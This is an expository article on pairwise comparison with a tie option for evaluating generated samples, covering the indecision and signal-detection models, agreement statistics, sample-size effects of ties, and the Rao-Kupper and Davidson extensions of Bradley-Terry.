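# Pairwise comparison with a tie option for judging generated samples

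## What a three-way comparison records and what makes a judgement reliable

Pairwise comparison is a method for judging things that have no natural unit of measurement. A judge looks at two items side by side and names the one that is better, heavier or more pleasant, and a count or a statistical model turns many such verdicts into a ranking. Psychologists developed the method in the nineteenth century using lifted weights and drawn lines. AI developers now use it to evaluate samples, which are individual outputs of a generative model, such as stories, translations, images or chatbot replies. Few samples have a right answer to check against, so a person, a model trained for the purpose or a prompted language model has to judge them. Many versions of the method include a tie option for pairs in which neither sample comes out ahead, so each comparison ends in a three-way verdict of better,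 worse or tie.

*Learning to Compare for Better Training and Evaluation* (Zhou and Xu, 2020) describes a comparator, a model that takes two samples and outputs a verdict on them. In one example, the samples are two chatbot replies to a friend who suggests walking over to the gym to meet some people. One reply is "That's a good idea, ok." and the other is "No, I do not like to." The comparator output a tie.

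Under absolute scoring, a human judge would grade each reply alone, say from 1 to 5, and might give both the acceptance and the slightly wooden refusal a 4. These scores show that both replies were decent. Under forced choice, the judge must name a winner. If neither reply seems better, the judge guesses, and the guess is recorded as if it were a firm preference. A tie option lets the judge record that neither seemed better, but not how good the replies were, so a tie between two excellent replies is recorded the same way as a tie between two dreadful ones.

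Some evaluations collect both kinds of record. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on Cohere's language model of that name, describes judges who first score each of two replies from 1 to 5 and then choose among five answers, from "much better" for one reply through "Tie" to "much better" for the other. For the final tally, Cohere's team merged the strong and weak preferences and gave half credit for ties, meaning half a win to each side:

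$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

A model with 300 wins, 200 ties and 300 losses has a win rate of 50%, and so does a model with 400 wins, 400 losses and no ties. The win rate is convenient, but it discards the number of ties, which is the only information the tie option added.

A judge that gives two replies equal scores will often prefer one when it compares them directly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 graded replies separately from 0 to 100, about 67% of pairs received identical scores. When the same model compared replies directly, with a tie option, it returned a tie on only 3.9% of 7,000 pairs. The test included 3,662 pairs that had equal scores although the reference verdict favoured one reply. Direct comparison picked a winner on 97.9% of those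 and was right on 78.5%. Most of the equal scores arose because the judge used few of the available grades.

### One piece of advice, three claims

Zhou and Xu wrote that a tie option for human judges can often make comparison "easier and more reliable". They offered this as a lesson from practice to explain why their comparator had a third output, and they did not test human judges with and without the option. Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, point to an earlier evaluation of the video-compression format JPEG XS, whose organisers justified a third answer for much the same reasons (less stress and fatigue, better reliability) and also presented no experiment.

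Hegelmaier allowed undecided answers in an 1852 study of how long lines look. Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, began his weight-lifting experiments in 1855 by forcing a choice, then discarded those results and let people say they were undecided. He gave each undecided answer half credit, counting it as half right and half wrong. According to *The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2019), the undecided answer lasted until signal detection theory took over in the mid-twentieth century. That theory models a judgement as a noisy inner impression that always falls on one side or the other of a cutoff, so the judge always has an answer. Experimenters still told people to guess when undecided, even though the theory does not allow for being undecided.

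The modern case for three-way comparison combines claims that need different evidence. One is that comparing samples is easier and more consistent than scoring them, which can be tested by having the same judges do both with the same samples. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* with 15 experts and 150 Chinese paintings. The experts' rankings agreed better when they came from comparisons than from 1-to-5 ratings. Kendall's W, which reaches 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The comparisons gave no absolute scale, so Zhao and colleagues needed the ratings to supply one.

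Every comparison in that study had a tie option, so the study provides no evidence for or against Zhou and Xu's claim that a tie option beats forced choice. Testing that claim requires two groups of comparisons that differ only in whether a tie is allowed. Evidence that comparison is better in general does not support it.

The remaining claim is that many verdicts on one sample make a more dependable score than a single verdict. Zhou and Xu argued that a model which labels a sample "human" or "machine" judges it only once, while a comparator can judge it against many others. More verdicts must help up to a point, since independent errors tend to cancel, but they don't remove errors that the verdicts share. If a judge favours long replies, fifty verdicts on a long reply will all have that bias, and the resulting score will look very steady despite it.

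### What a tie can mean

Judges give the same answer, "tie", for at least four different reasons.

Judges sometimes record a tie because they can't perceive a difference. If a photograph is saved twenty times, with each copy compressed slightly more than the one before, nobody can tell neighbouring copies apart. Every neighbouring pair is judged a tie, yet the first copy is plainly better than the last. A ranking method that treated each tie as proof of equal quality would rank all twenty copies as equal. An unnoticed difference can matter more in text. If two translations of a contract differ only by one digit in a date, a judge who skims will see no difference, even though one translation is seriously wrong.

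The samples may also be different but equally good. The gym replies are an example, since one is clearly a yes and the other a no. This case is hard because the two are equal only by a particular standard. Both are equally good as valid replies, but the acceptance is friendlier. The equality is also only approximate. Polishing the refusal's grammar would improve it slightly, and many judges would still call the pair a tie. If the two had been exactly equal before, that improvement would have made the refusal better than the acceptance.

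A judge may also record a tie because they are unsure which reply is better. For example, two replies to a parent's question give different doses of the same medicine, and the judge is not a pharmacist. At most one dose is right. The judge knows that the replies differ in quality, probably by a great deal, but not which is better. Of all the kinds of tie, this one hides the largest difference in quality. Unlike the tie between the gym replies, which no amount of reading would settle, it could be resolved in a minute with a reference book.

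Finally, both samples may be bad. In another of Zhou and Xu's examples, someone invites Jim for a few beers after dinner. The candidate replies are "I do not know about it" and "No, it is not good", both of which a fluent speaker would be unlikely to say. Their comparator ranked the second higher, on the principle that vague, all-purpose replies are worse. That is a defensible judgement of relative quality, but a developer could not learn from it, or from a tie, whether either reply is fit to send.

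Some recent instructions to judges try to separate these cases. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) lists "Tie" and "Both Fail" as distinct answers. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) reserves "Tie" for replies that are equally good on a stated criterion and adds a fourth label, "Both bad / cannot judge". This keeps the meaning of a tie clear, but the fourth label doesn't distinguish two wrong replies from a comparison the judge wasn't able to assess. Under the same instructions, judges consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the replies are equally correct and handle the supplied information equally well. The number of ties therefore depends on rules like this as well as on the samples.

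Zhou and Xu did not make these distinctions. They justified the third verdict, "indistinguishable", by saying that two samples can have similar quality, then in the next sentence described it as the model's way to express uncertainty. Similar quality and uncertainty may be much the same for a comparator, but they are close to opposites for a person choosing between two doses, and half credit treats them identically.

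### Four senses of reliability

*Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) starts from three senses of reliability that the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff distinguished. Reproducibility is agreement between judges who work independently. Stability is a judge's self-consistency, which researchers measure by giving the judge the same items again after some time and counting how often the answer changes. Accuracy is closeness to a known truth. Generated text mostly lacks a known truth, so experimenters use tasks that have one, such as asking which of two pictures contains more dots.

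Statistics supplies a further sense, precision: how small a difference a given number of judgements can detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb. Let δ be the distance between a model's true win rate and 50%. Detecting that the model is better, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of success, takes roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

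judgements. A model that wins 56% of the time has δ = 0.06 and needs about 731. Halve the margin and the number quadruples. Lee's count covers decisive verdicts only, with ties discarded beforehand, so if a quarter of comparisons ended in ties the evaluation would need about 975 pairs to yield 731 usable ones. Lee also warns against treating an inconclusive evaluation as proof that two models are equal, since it may only mean that the evaluation was too small. That is a separate matter from ties on individual pairs. Two models can split their comparisons evenly without a single tie.

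A format can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Two judges who answer "tie" to every pair without comparing the samples will agree perfectly with each other and give the same answers if asked again. Forced choice has a similar problem. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, stress that people who guess when undecided may favour the first or the second item. If two judges share this bias, their guesses will match for reasons unrelated to the samples.

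Measures of reliability conflict less sharply in real data. In a dot-counting experiment by Jenadeleh and colleagues, the same people answered with and without a "not sure" option. Their answers followed the true dot counts more closely when they had the option (a rank correlation of 0.87, against 0.83 without it), but the estimate of the just noticeable difference was slightly less precise (a confidence interval 3.40 dots wide, against 3.11). Whether the option made the judgements more reliable therefore depends on which measure matters to the experimenter.

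Disagreement between judges can also mislead. Suppose a lenient judge scores three stories 5, 4 and 3, and a strict one scores them 4, 3 and 2. They disagree on every score but rank the stories in the same order, so they would agree on every comparison. Amidei and colleagues argue from this sort of case that researchers should report correlation alongside agreement, and that some disagreement about language is legitimate because readers differ. The example also suggests that part of the advantage of comparison is that it removes differences in strictness, although differences in taste remain.

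### Agreement beyond chance

The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two judges would reach by luck. If P(A) is the share of items on which they agree and P(E) the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

Suppose two judges agree on 70% of pairs. Under forced choice, if each judge picks each side half the time, they would agree by chance on 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% of pairs, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. With a tie option, if each judge uses the three answers equally often, chance agreement drops to a third and kappa is (0.70 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.55. Raw agreement rates from the two formats should not be compared directly, because the same 70% is further above chance when there are three answers.

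Kappa does not fully solve the problem, because judges rarely use the three answers equally often. If both judges call 10% of pairs ties and split the rest evenly between "better" and "worse", chance agreement is 41.5% and the same 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49. If they call 80% of pairs ties, chance agreement rises to 66% and kappa falls to 0.12. A kappa from three-way verdicts therefore means little unless the share of ties is reported with it. Basic kappa also gives a disagreement between "better" and "tie" the same weight as one between "better" and "worse".

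There is no settled threshold for a good kappa. Krippendorff discards data below 0.67 and calls anything from there to 0.8 tentative. Landis and Koch are more lenient, calling values above 0.4 moderate and above 0.6 substantial. Zhou and Xu reported 0.53 for direct scoring and 0.76 for comparison, which falls in a higher category on both scales. Their check was small, with 20 samples per format, and the two formats used different samples. For the comparison figure, judges compared each sample with four others, and its number of wins became a grade from 1 to 5. Each of those grades pools four verdicts, while a direct score reflects only one, so the higher kappa may owe as much to pooling as to comparison.

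## Why forced guesses add noise, and when they carry information

When two judges with identical taste both find a pair too close to call, forced choice makes each of them guess, and half the time their guesses will differ. A tie option would let both give the same answer. Whether it would also measure the samples better depends on how judges choose when neither sample seems better. Psychologists have two rival accounts of this, one in which the judge has nothing to go on and guesses, and another in which the judge always has a faint leaning that a forced answer brings out.

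### The indecision model

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana developed the first account, the indecision model, for experiments in which people compare two simple stimuli, such as striped patches that differ in contrast. Each stimulus produces a noisy impression of its strength, so the same patch looks a little stronger on one viewing than on the next. In the model, these impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on a value that rises with the stimulus's physical strength. Generated samples have no physical strength, so the counterpart to that central value is latent quality, the unobserved number that a statistical model assigns to a sample to explain the verdicts.

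The judge works with the difference between the two impressions, D = S₂ − S₁, where S₁ is the impression of whichever sample came first. Because both impressions are noisy, D is noisier than either and has a variance of 2. Two boundaries, δ₁ and δ₂, divide the range of D into three regions. Below δ₁ the judge prefers the first sample, above δ₂ the second. In between lies the indecision zone, where the difference is too small for the judge to name a winner. If the second sample is better by Δ on average, then

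$$P(\text{first}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta_1 - \Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P(\text{second}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta_2 - \Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the remaining probability belongs to "undecided". With Δ = 1 and boundaries at −1 and +1, the judge prefers the second sample 50% of the time, prefers the first 8% of the time and is undecided on the other 42%.

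With the same boundaries, a judge would name a winner between two identical samples about 48% of the time, because noise alone often moves D outside the zone. Something similar happens in food testing, where Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, call it well established that a sizeable share of people given identical samples state a preference even when they can answer "no preference".

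The boundaries can be at different distances from zero. A judge with boundaries at −2 and +1 needs less evidence to pick the second sample than the first. If the two samples are identical, this judge would pick the second 24% of the time and the first 8%. A tie option doesn't remove this bias, but showing each pair in both orders reveals it. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana reanalysed data from three people detecting faint patches and found order biases in opposite directions in two of them and none in the third.

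### What happens to undecided judgements under forced choice

Forced choice doesn't change the impressions or boundaries, but the judge must now guess "first" or "second" whenever undecided. If κ is the share of these guesses that go to "first", the recorded share of "first" answers is P(first) + κ · P(undecided).

Suppose that a judge with a tie option prefers sample A to sample B 40% of the time, prefers B 20% of the time and calls a tie the remaining 40%, whichever sample comes first. Without the tie option, the judge must guess on the ties, and it picks the first sample in 80% of them. Sample A then wins 72% of comparisons when it comes first (0.40 + 0.8 × 0.40) and 48% when it comes second (0.40 + 0.2 × 0.40). An experimenter who always showed A second would conclude that B was slightly better, although the judge prefers A twice as often as B. Randomising the order leaves the guesses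 in the data but stops them from favouring either sample, so A wins 60% of comparisons on average, the same as its score when each tie counts as half a win.

Guessing can also make it impossible to tell what the judges perceived. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana fitted their model to data from two people who compared vertical lines with a horizontal one. Orientation is known to change how long a line looks, so a model that ignores orientation should fit poorly, and it did fit the three-way answers very poorly. On forced answers from the same two people, it fitted almost as well as the correct model if the analyst assumed that they were sometimes undecided, but poorly if they were assumed never to be. Forced answers contain no evidence about which assumption is right, so with those answers alone the experiment could not have settled whether orientation matters.

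Their simulations compared three-way answers, forced choice, and a format in which the judge says only "same" or "different". They drew 2,000 sets of true values for the boundaries and for sensitivity to contrast. For each set, they simulated 40 answers in each order at each of 11 contrast levels, 880 in all, and then tried to recover the true values. Three-way answers gave the most accurate estimates, followed by "same" or "different" answers and then forced choice. Forced choice was especially poor at recovering the boundaries, because a wide zone with one guessing habit can produce nearly the same answers as a narrow zone with another. The ranking stayed the same when the simulated judges sometimes pressed the wrong key.

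The simulations show how much harm guessing does if the indecision model is true, but they don't test the model, because it generated the data. They also assume a lot of indecision. The simulated judges' boundaries were drawn from −4 to −2 on one side and from 2 to 4 on the other, so the judges would be undecided about two equal stimuli at least 84% of the time. Judges who are seldom undecided add less noise by guessing, so a tie option helps less.

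### How much precision a tie option adds

The gain is easy to calculate for a plain win rate. Score each win as 1, each tie as ½ and each loss as 0. If w is the share of wins and t the share of ties, the average score is m = w + t/2. The average of the squared scores is w + t/4, which equals m − t/4. Subtracting m² gives the variance of a single judgement under half credit:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{half credit}} = m(1-m) - \frac{t}{4}$$

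Now force the judge to choose, and suppose that a fair coin settles every would-be tie (a pair on which the judge would have answered "tie" if allowed). The average is still m, but every score is now 0 or 1, so the variance is

$$\text{Var}_{\text{forced}} = m(1-m)$$

The difference, t/4, is the variance of a coin flip (¼) multiplied by the share of comparisons that a coin flip decides.

With 40% wins, 40% ties and 20% losses, the average score m is 0.6. The variance is 0.24 under forced choice and 0.14 with half credit for ties. The number of judgements needed for a given standard error is proportional to the variance, so the tie option reduces it by about 42%, from 1,000 to 583 for example. With the same average score and only 10% ties, the reduction is about 10%. A tie option therefore helps most when the samples are hard to tell apart, provided that judges forced to choose between them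 would guess at random.

### When guesses are better than coin flips

If an undecided judge would guess right more often than chance, recording a tie loses a little information. Another short calculation shows how often those guesses must be right for forced choice to work better than allowing ties.

Keep the same example, in which A is the better sample, and let q be the share of would-be ties on which the forced answer is A. Sample A's forced win rate is then 0.4 + 0.4q, which exceeds 50% by a margin of M = 0.4q − 0.1. What matters for separating the samples is the size of this margin relative to the standard deviation of one judgement. With the tie option the margin is 0.1 and the variance 0.14. Under forced choice the variance is ¼ − M². The two formats separate the samples equally well when

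$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{\tfrac14 - M^2}} = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.14}}$$

which gives M ≈ 0.129 and q ≈ 0.57. Forced choice does better if the judge is right on more than about 57% of would-be ties. In general, it does better if it widens the margin by a factor of more than 1/√(1 − t), which here is 1.29. The bar is lower for closer pairs. If the margin with ties were 2 percentage points instead of 10, with the same share of ties, the break-even would be about 51.5%, although the judge's guesses about such a close pair would presumably be worse too.

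Peirce and Jastrow (1885), in *On Small Differences in Sensation*, collected data that fit this calculation well. They tested whether there is a smallest perceptible difference, below which people are wrong as often as they are right. A modified post-office scale pressed on the finger of the subject, who was either Peirce or Jastrow. The operator either added a small weight and then removed it, or did the reverse, and the subject had to say which had happened. The colours of a shuffled pack of cards determined the order. The subject also rated confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that it "seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

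When they reported zero confidence, Peirce was right 62% of the time, and Jastrow was right 70% of the time in one series and 67% in another with smaller weights. The table counts every zero-confidence guess as one that would have been a tie if ties were allowed. Its last column shows how many comparisons, with ties allowed and given half credit, would be as informative as 100 forced ones.

| Subject and added weights | Share of would-be ties | Right when forced | Break-even | Comparisons needed to match 100 forced ones |
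|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce, 15 to 60 g | 63% | 62% | 63% | 89 |
| Jastrow, 15 to 60 g | 57% | 70% | 65% | 136 |
| Jastrow, 5 to 20 g | 93% | 67% | 57% | 395 |

None of these guesses look random. Even so, giving ties half credit would have worked slightly better than forced choice for Peirce, because his few confident answers were so often right. It would have worked worse for Jastrow, and with the small weights it would have lost most of the information, because he would have answered "tie" on nearly every trial.

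Giving a confidence rating of zero after a forced answer may not be quite the same as choosing "tie" when that option is available. Some of Jastrow's success may also have come from counting cards rather than from what he felt with his finger. Each pack had 12 cards of one colour and 13 of the other, and the authors admit that he fell into an unconscious habit of keeping count and answering accordingly.

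*Functional Frequency Discrimination From Cortical Somatosensory Stimulation in Humans* (Kramer, Lamorie-Foote and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result in three epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain. The patients had to say which of two electrical stimulations had the higher frequency, and whether they were guessing. They were right on 69.6% of the guesses and 94.2% of the other answers. But they said they were guessing on only 18.1% of trials, or about 23 guesses. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so this is much weaker evidence than Peirce and Jastrow's thousands of trials.

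### A judge who always has a leaning

Signal detection theory assumes that the judge always leans toward one sample, even if only faintly. On this account, forced guesses can be better than chance because they follow that leaning, and an "undecided" answer means only that the leaning was too weak for the judge to bother reporting.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana object that the theory is inconsistent. Its standard account of forced choice has a single cutoff and no region of indecision, but its standard account of "same" or "different" answers includes such a region around zero, where the two stimuli seem equal. Whether people can perceive equality seems unlikely to depend on whether the experimenter asks about it.

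A defender of the theory can reply that people who feel undecided may still have a leaning that a forced answer would reveal. Peirce and Jastrow concluded that people often overlook faint sensations that still guide their answers.

Even if the defender is right that forced guesses carry information, a tie option doesn't always waste information. In the example with 40% wins, 40% ties and 20% losses, assume normally distributed noise and tie boundaries equally far from zero, and let the judge follow every leaning when forced. Sample A then wins about 61.6% of forced comparisons, so the judge is right on only 54% of the would-be ties, below the 57% at which forcing a choice would break even. The tie option still saves about 21% of the judgements, half of what it saved when the guesses were coin flips.

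This is because forced choice gives a faint leaning the same weight as a strong one. Half credit loses the direction of the faint leanings but keeps the fact that they were faint, which is more useful in this example. Under the same assumptions, for two samples of almost equal quality, the saving is greatest at about 46% ties and disappears at about 78%. Signal detection theory is therefore a weak objection to the tie option in general, but a good one when a judge uses it as often as Jastrow would have with the small weights, 93% of the time.

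*Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* (Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner, 2019) tests the two models most directly. Participants saw a striped patch, close to horizontal in some trials, and said whether it pointed up or down relative to a reference point they imagined on the right or left. Changing the reference point's side reverses the correct answer for a given tilt. Someone who sees the patch as slightly tilted will therefore switch keys when the side changes, while someone who favours the "up" key will keep pressing it. Of 32 participants, 30 had a bias in what they saw and 15 in how they decided.

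Linares and colleagues then asked which model better explained the decision biases. In the signal detection model, a biased person has shifted the cutoff. In the indecision model, a biased person guesses one answer more often than the other inside the zone. They fitted both models to 19 sets of answers with decision biases, each from one person in one condition. The signal detection model explained 18 of the 19 sets better. It explained all 19 better than a simpler indecision model with boundaries at equal distances from zero.

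This counts against the idea that biased people guess without regard to the stimulus whenever they are undecided, but the evidence is weaker than 18 out of 19 makes it seem. The measure that Linares and colleagues used penalises a model for each extra parameter, and the full indecision model has two more than its rival. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana had already shown that both accounts can fit forced answers almost equally well, and when the fits are that close, the penalty makes the simpler model win. *Independent-channels models of temporal-order judgment revisited* (2024) notes that, for judgements about timing, tasks with more than two answers have distinguished such accounts better.

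The experiment also didn't test three-way verdicts directly. Participants judged single patches rather than pairs, and they couldn't answer "undecided". The results therefore can't show how often they would have used a tie option, or whether it would have made their answers more precise.

### Judges who call too many ties

Two judges who are equally good at judging quality can differ widely in when they call a tie. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana estimated separate boundaries for each observer in a contrast task and found that the width of the indecision zone and the direction and size of the bias varied between observers.

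When ties earn half credit, a wide tie zone pulls every score towards 50%. In the earlier pair, the second sample is better by 1 on average. A judge with boundaries at −0.5 and +0.5 would call a tie 22% of the time and give the better sample a score of 75%. A judge with the same impressions but boundaries at −2 and +2 would call a tie 74% of the time and give it a score of 61%. If two developers used different pools of judges, the same improvement could look large in one evaluation and small in the other. Statistical models such as Rao-Kupper and Davidson deal with this by estimating the tendency to tie separately from quality.

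A large part of forced choice's appeal is that it removes the judge's threshold for saying "tie" from the record. *Are you sure?* (2020), a study of vision testing, describes researchers as accepting lucky guesses in order to remove such personal standards. Removing them makes scores comparable only if judges still lean toward one sample when they would otherwise call a tie. If the judge with the wide zone flips a coin instead, the better sample's forced score is also 61%, with more noise.

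A judge's threshold can also move during a study. When Jastrow went from the larger weights to the smaller ones, his share of zeros rose from 57% to 93%. The greater difficulty of feeling smaller differences must explain some of the rise. But he and Peirce report that his accuracy had clearly improved by then while his confidence collapsed, and they attribute this to his no longer having the largest difference fresh in his memory. Someone who has just judged a run of very unequal replies might also become quicker or slower to call the next pair a tie.

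People also tend to under-report what they perceive. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) tested people who were shown an unexpected line while attending to something else, then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Those who said no still did better than chance, as a group, when forced to answer questions about the line. The experimenters also included trials without a line to measure how readily people said yes, and found that participants as a whole leaned towards no. Answering "don't know" on a knowledge test can also hide partial knowledge, a drawback listed in *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the “Don’t Know” Response Option* (2024). For example, someone may be able to rule out two of the choices but not settle on one.

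A judge who is paid per comparison can finish sooner by calling a tie than by reading two long replies closely, and that tie looks the same as one from a judge who read both and couldn't decide. But if judges are told to use "tie" only as a last resort, they will make some of the guesses that the option was meant to remove.

Food researchers can check how people use the tie option by including pairs known to be identical. Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015), in *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, combine these "placebo" pairs with real ones to estimate the bias in people's answers and correct the measured difference. The method works less well for text, because judges can see that two replies match word for word, whereas tasters can't be sure that two cups hold the same juice. Two different replies from the same model would make a better placebo. They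 may differ in quality on any one prompt, but neither set should win overall, and the share of ties would show how readily a judge chooses a tie when the systems don't differ.

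## Statistical models that turn wins, losses and ties into quality scores

A high share of ties can mean that two samples are close in quality or that the judge is reluctant to name a winner. Only verdicts on many pairs can distinguish these explanations. A statistical model assigns each sample, or each system that produces samples, a latent quality score, and fitting the model finds the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Most such models extend the Bradley-Terry model, which originally did not allow ties.

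*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. If system i has quality $x_i$ and strength $\pi_i = e^{x_i}$, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_i - x_j)}}$$

A system's chance of winning depends only on the difference in quality between the two systems. A difference of 0 gives each side a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives the better system 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. So if A is 1 ahead of B and B is 1 ahead of C, the model predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time, even if no judge has compared them.

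In the Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities of winning and losing add up to 1, so a tie has zero probability whatever the scores. Analysts who want to use the model therefore have to get rid of any ties first.

### Dropping, splitting or flipping

In the earlier example of 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses, dropping the ties leaves 40 wins out of 60, or 67%, which corresponds to a quality difference of 0.69. Half credit gives 60 points out of 100 and a difference of 0.41. Random assignment, which settles each tie with a coin flip, also gives 0.41 on average, but the flips alone could easily move the result between 0.16 and 0.66. There is little reason to assign ties at random, since half credit gives the same average without that noise.

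The choice between dropping ties and giving half credit is harder. Suppose 1,000 comparisons produce 10 wins, 5 losses and 985 ties. Dropping the ties gives a score difference of 0.69, based on only 15 verdicts, while half credit gives 0.01. If the same judge rarely calls ties on other pairs, the 985 ties are strong evidence that these two samples are nearly equal. If the judge calls a tie on almost everything, the ties are weak evidence and the 10 wins and 5 losses should count for more. Neither workaround accounts for how often the judge calls ties on other pairs.

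### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Two extensions of Bradley-Terry include ties by adding one parameter for how readily judges call them. Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, has the parameter θ, which is at least 1:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \theta \pi_j}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\,\pi_i \pi_j}{(\pi_i + \theta \pi_j)(\theta \pi_i + \pi_j)}$$

To win, a system must in effect beat an opponent θ times as strong as the real one. At θ = 1, ties are impossible and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

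Davidson's model, from 1970, has the parameter ν, which is at least 0:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j + \nu g}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu g}{\pi_i + \pi_j + \nu g}, \qquad g = \sqrt{\pi_i \pi_j}$$

Here g is the geometric mean of the two strengths, and a tie is like a third competitor with strength νg. When ν = 0, ties have zero probability and the model again reduces to Bradley-Terry.

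Both parameters are easiest to understand for samples of equal quality. Setting $\pi_i = \pi_j$ in the Rao-Kupper formula cancels the strengths and leaves

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\theta^2 - 1}{(1 + \theta)^2} = \frac{\theta - 1}{\theta + 1}$$

while the Davidson formula becomes ν / (2 + ν). Judges who call a tie on a third of equal pairs therefore have θ = 2 in one model and ν = 1 in the other. Some authors write 2ν where this version has ν, so published values of ν are not always comparable.

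The two models explain ties differently. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges cannot detect small differences and will declare a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold. This threshold is the logarithm of θ, so when θ = 2, a judge calls a tie whenever the perceived difference is smaller than 0.69. The model is very close to the indecision model described earlier, with boundaries equally far from zero and a slightly different bell curve for the noise.

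Davidson started instead from the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom, which says that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is available. If diners choose soup twice as often as salad, they should still do so after the restaurant adds a sandwich, though both will sell less. Similarly, adding a tie option to a comparison should not change the ratio of wins to losses. Davidson also required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, and the formula follows from these two conditions.

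If two samples differ in quality by 1, their strengths are e ≈ 2.718 and 1. With θ = 2, Rao-Kupper gives the better sample a 2.718 / (2.718 + 2) = 57.6% chance of winning and the worse sample a 1 / (1 + 2 × 2.718) = 15.5% chance. The remaining 26.9% are ties. With ν = 1, the Davidson denominator is 2.718 + 1 + 1.649 = 5.367, which gives the better sample 50.6% wins, 18.6% losses and 30.7% ties. The last two rows of the table show the quality difference that a Bradley-Terry fit would give in each case if an analyst dropped the ties or counted each one as half a win for both samples.

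| | Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | Davidson, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Better sample wins | 57.6% | 50.6% |
| Tie | 26.9% | 30.7% |
| Better sample loses | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Wins per loss | 3.71 | 2.72 |
| Fitted difference, ties dropped | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Fitted difference, half credit | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Without a tie option, the better sample gets 2.72 wins per loss under the Bradley-Terry model. The Davidson model preserves that ratio, so dropping the ties recovers the true difference. Under the Rao-Kupper model, the ratio rises to 3.71 because the threshold turns the weakest preferences into ties, and these are the most likely to favor the worse sample. Dropping the ties then exaggerates the difference. Counting each tie as half a win for each sample understates the difference under both Davidson and Rao-Kupper.

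Luce's axiom implies that judges forced to decide their would-be ties would pick the better sample 73% of the time, exactly as often as in their decisive verdicts, which seems implausible. Under the Rao-Kupper model, they would pick it only 58% of the time if they followed their faint leanings. In the brain-stimulation experiment by Kramer and colleagues, patients were right much less often when they said they were guessing, which looks more like Rao-Kupper's threshold. But the patients probably guessed more on the harder trials, so pooling easy and hard trials could produce a gap by itself.

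Results from one pair of samples can't show which model is right, but results from several pairs of different difficulty could. For 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses, Davidson gives a quality difference of 0.69 and Rao-Kupper gives 0.49, and both reproduce the three counts exactly. The share of ties is proportional to the share of wins multiplied by the share of losses in Rao-Kupper, and to the square root of that product in Davidson, so ties become rare more slowly in Davidson as pairs become more lopsided. With the parameters used above, a system that wins 90% of its comparisons would tie 7.3% and lose 2.7% under Rao-Kupper, compared with 9.1% and 0.9% under Davidson.

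### How coin flips shrink quality differences

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens when judges follow the Rao-Kupper model but have no tie option. They assume that a judge forced to choose on a would-be tie picks each sample half the time. An analyst then fits Bradley-Terry to the forced answers. Even with unlimited data, a true difference of Δ leads to a fitted difference of

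$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\!\left(\frac{2\theta + (1 + \theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1 + \theta^2 + 2\theta e^{-\Delta}}\right)$$

The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the fit makes samples look closer in quality than they are.

The pair in the table shows where the formula comes from. With θ = 2 and a true difference of 1, the better sample wins 57.6% of comparisons outright and gets half of the 26.9% that would have been ties, for a total of 71.0%. In the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of log(0.710 / 0.290) ≈ 0.90 produces that win rate.

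The shrinkage never exceeds log((1 + θ²) / 2θ), which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. It is proportionally greatest for close pairs. If judges call a tie on a share t of equally good pairs, the formula multiplies small differences by about 1 − t², so they shrink by 11% when a third of such pairs are tied and by 44% when two thirds are.

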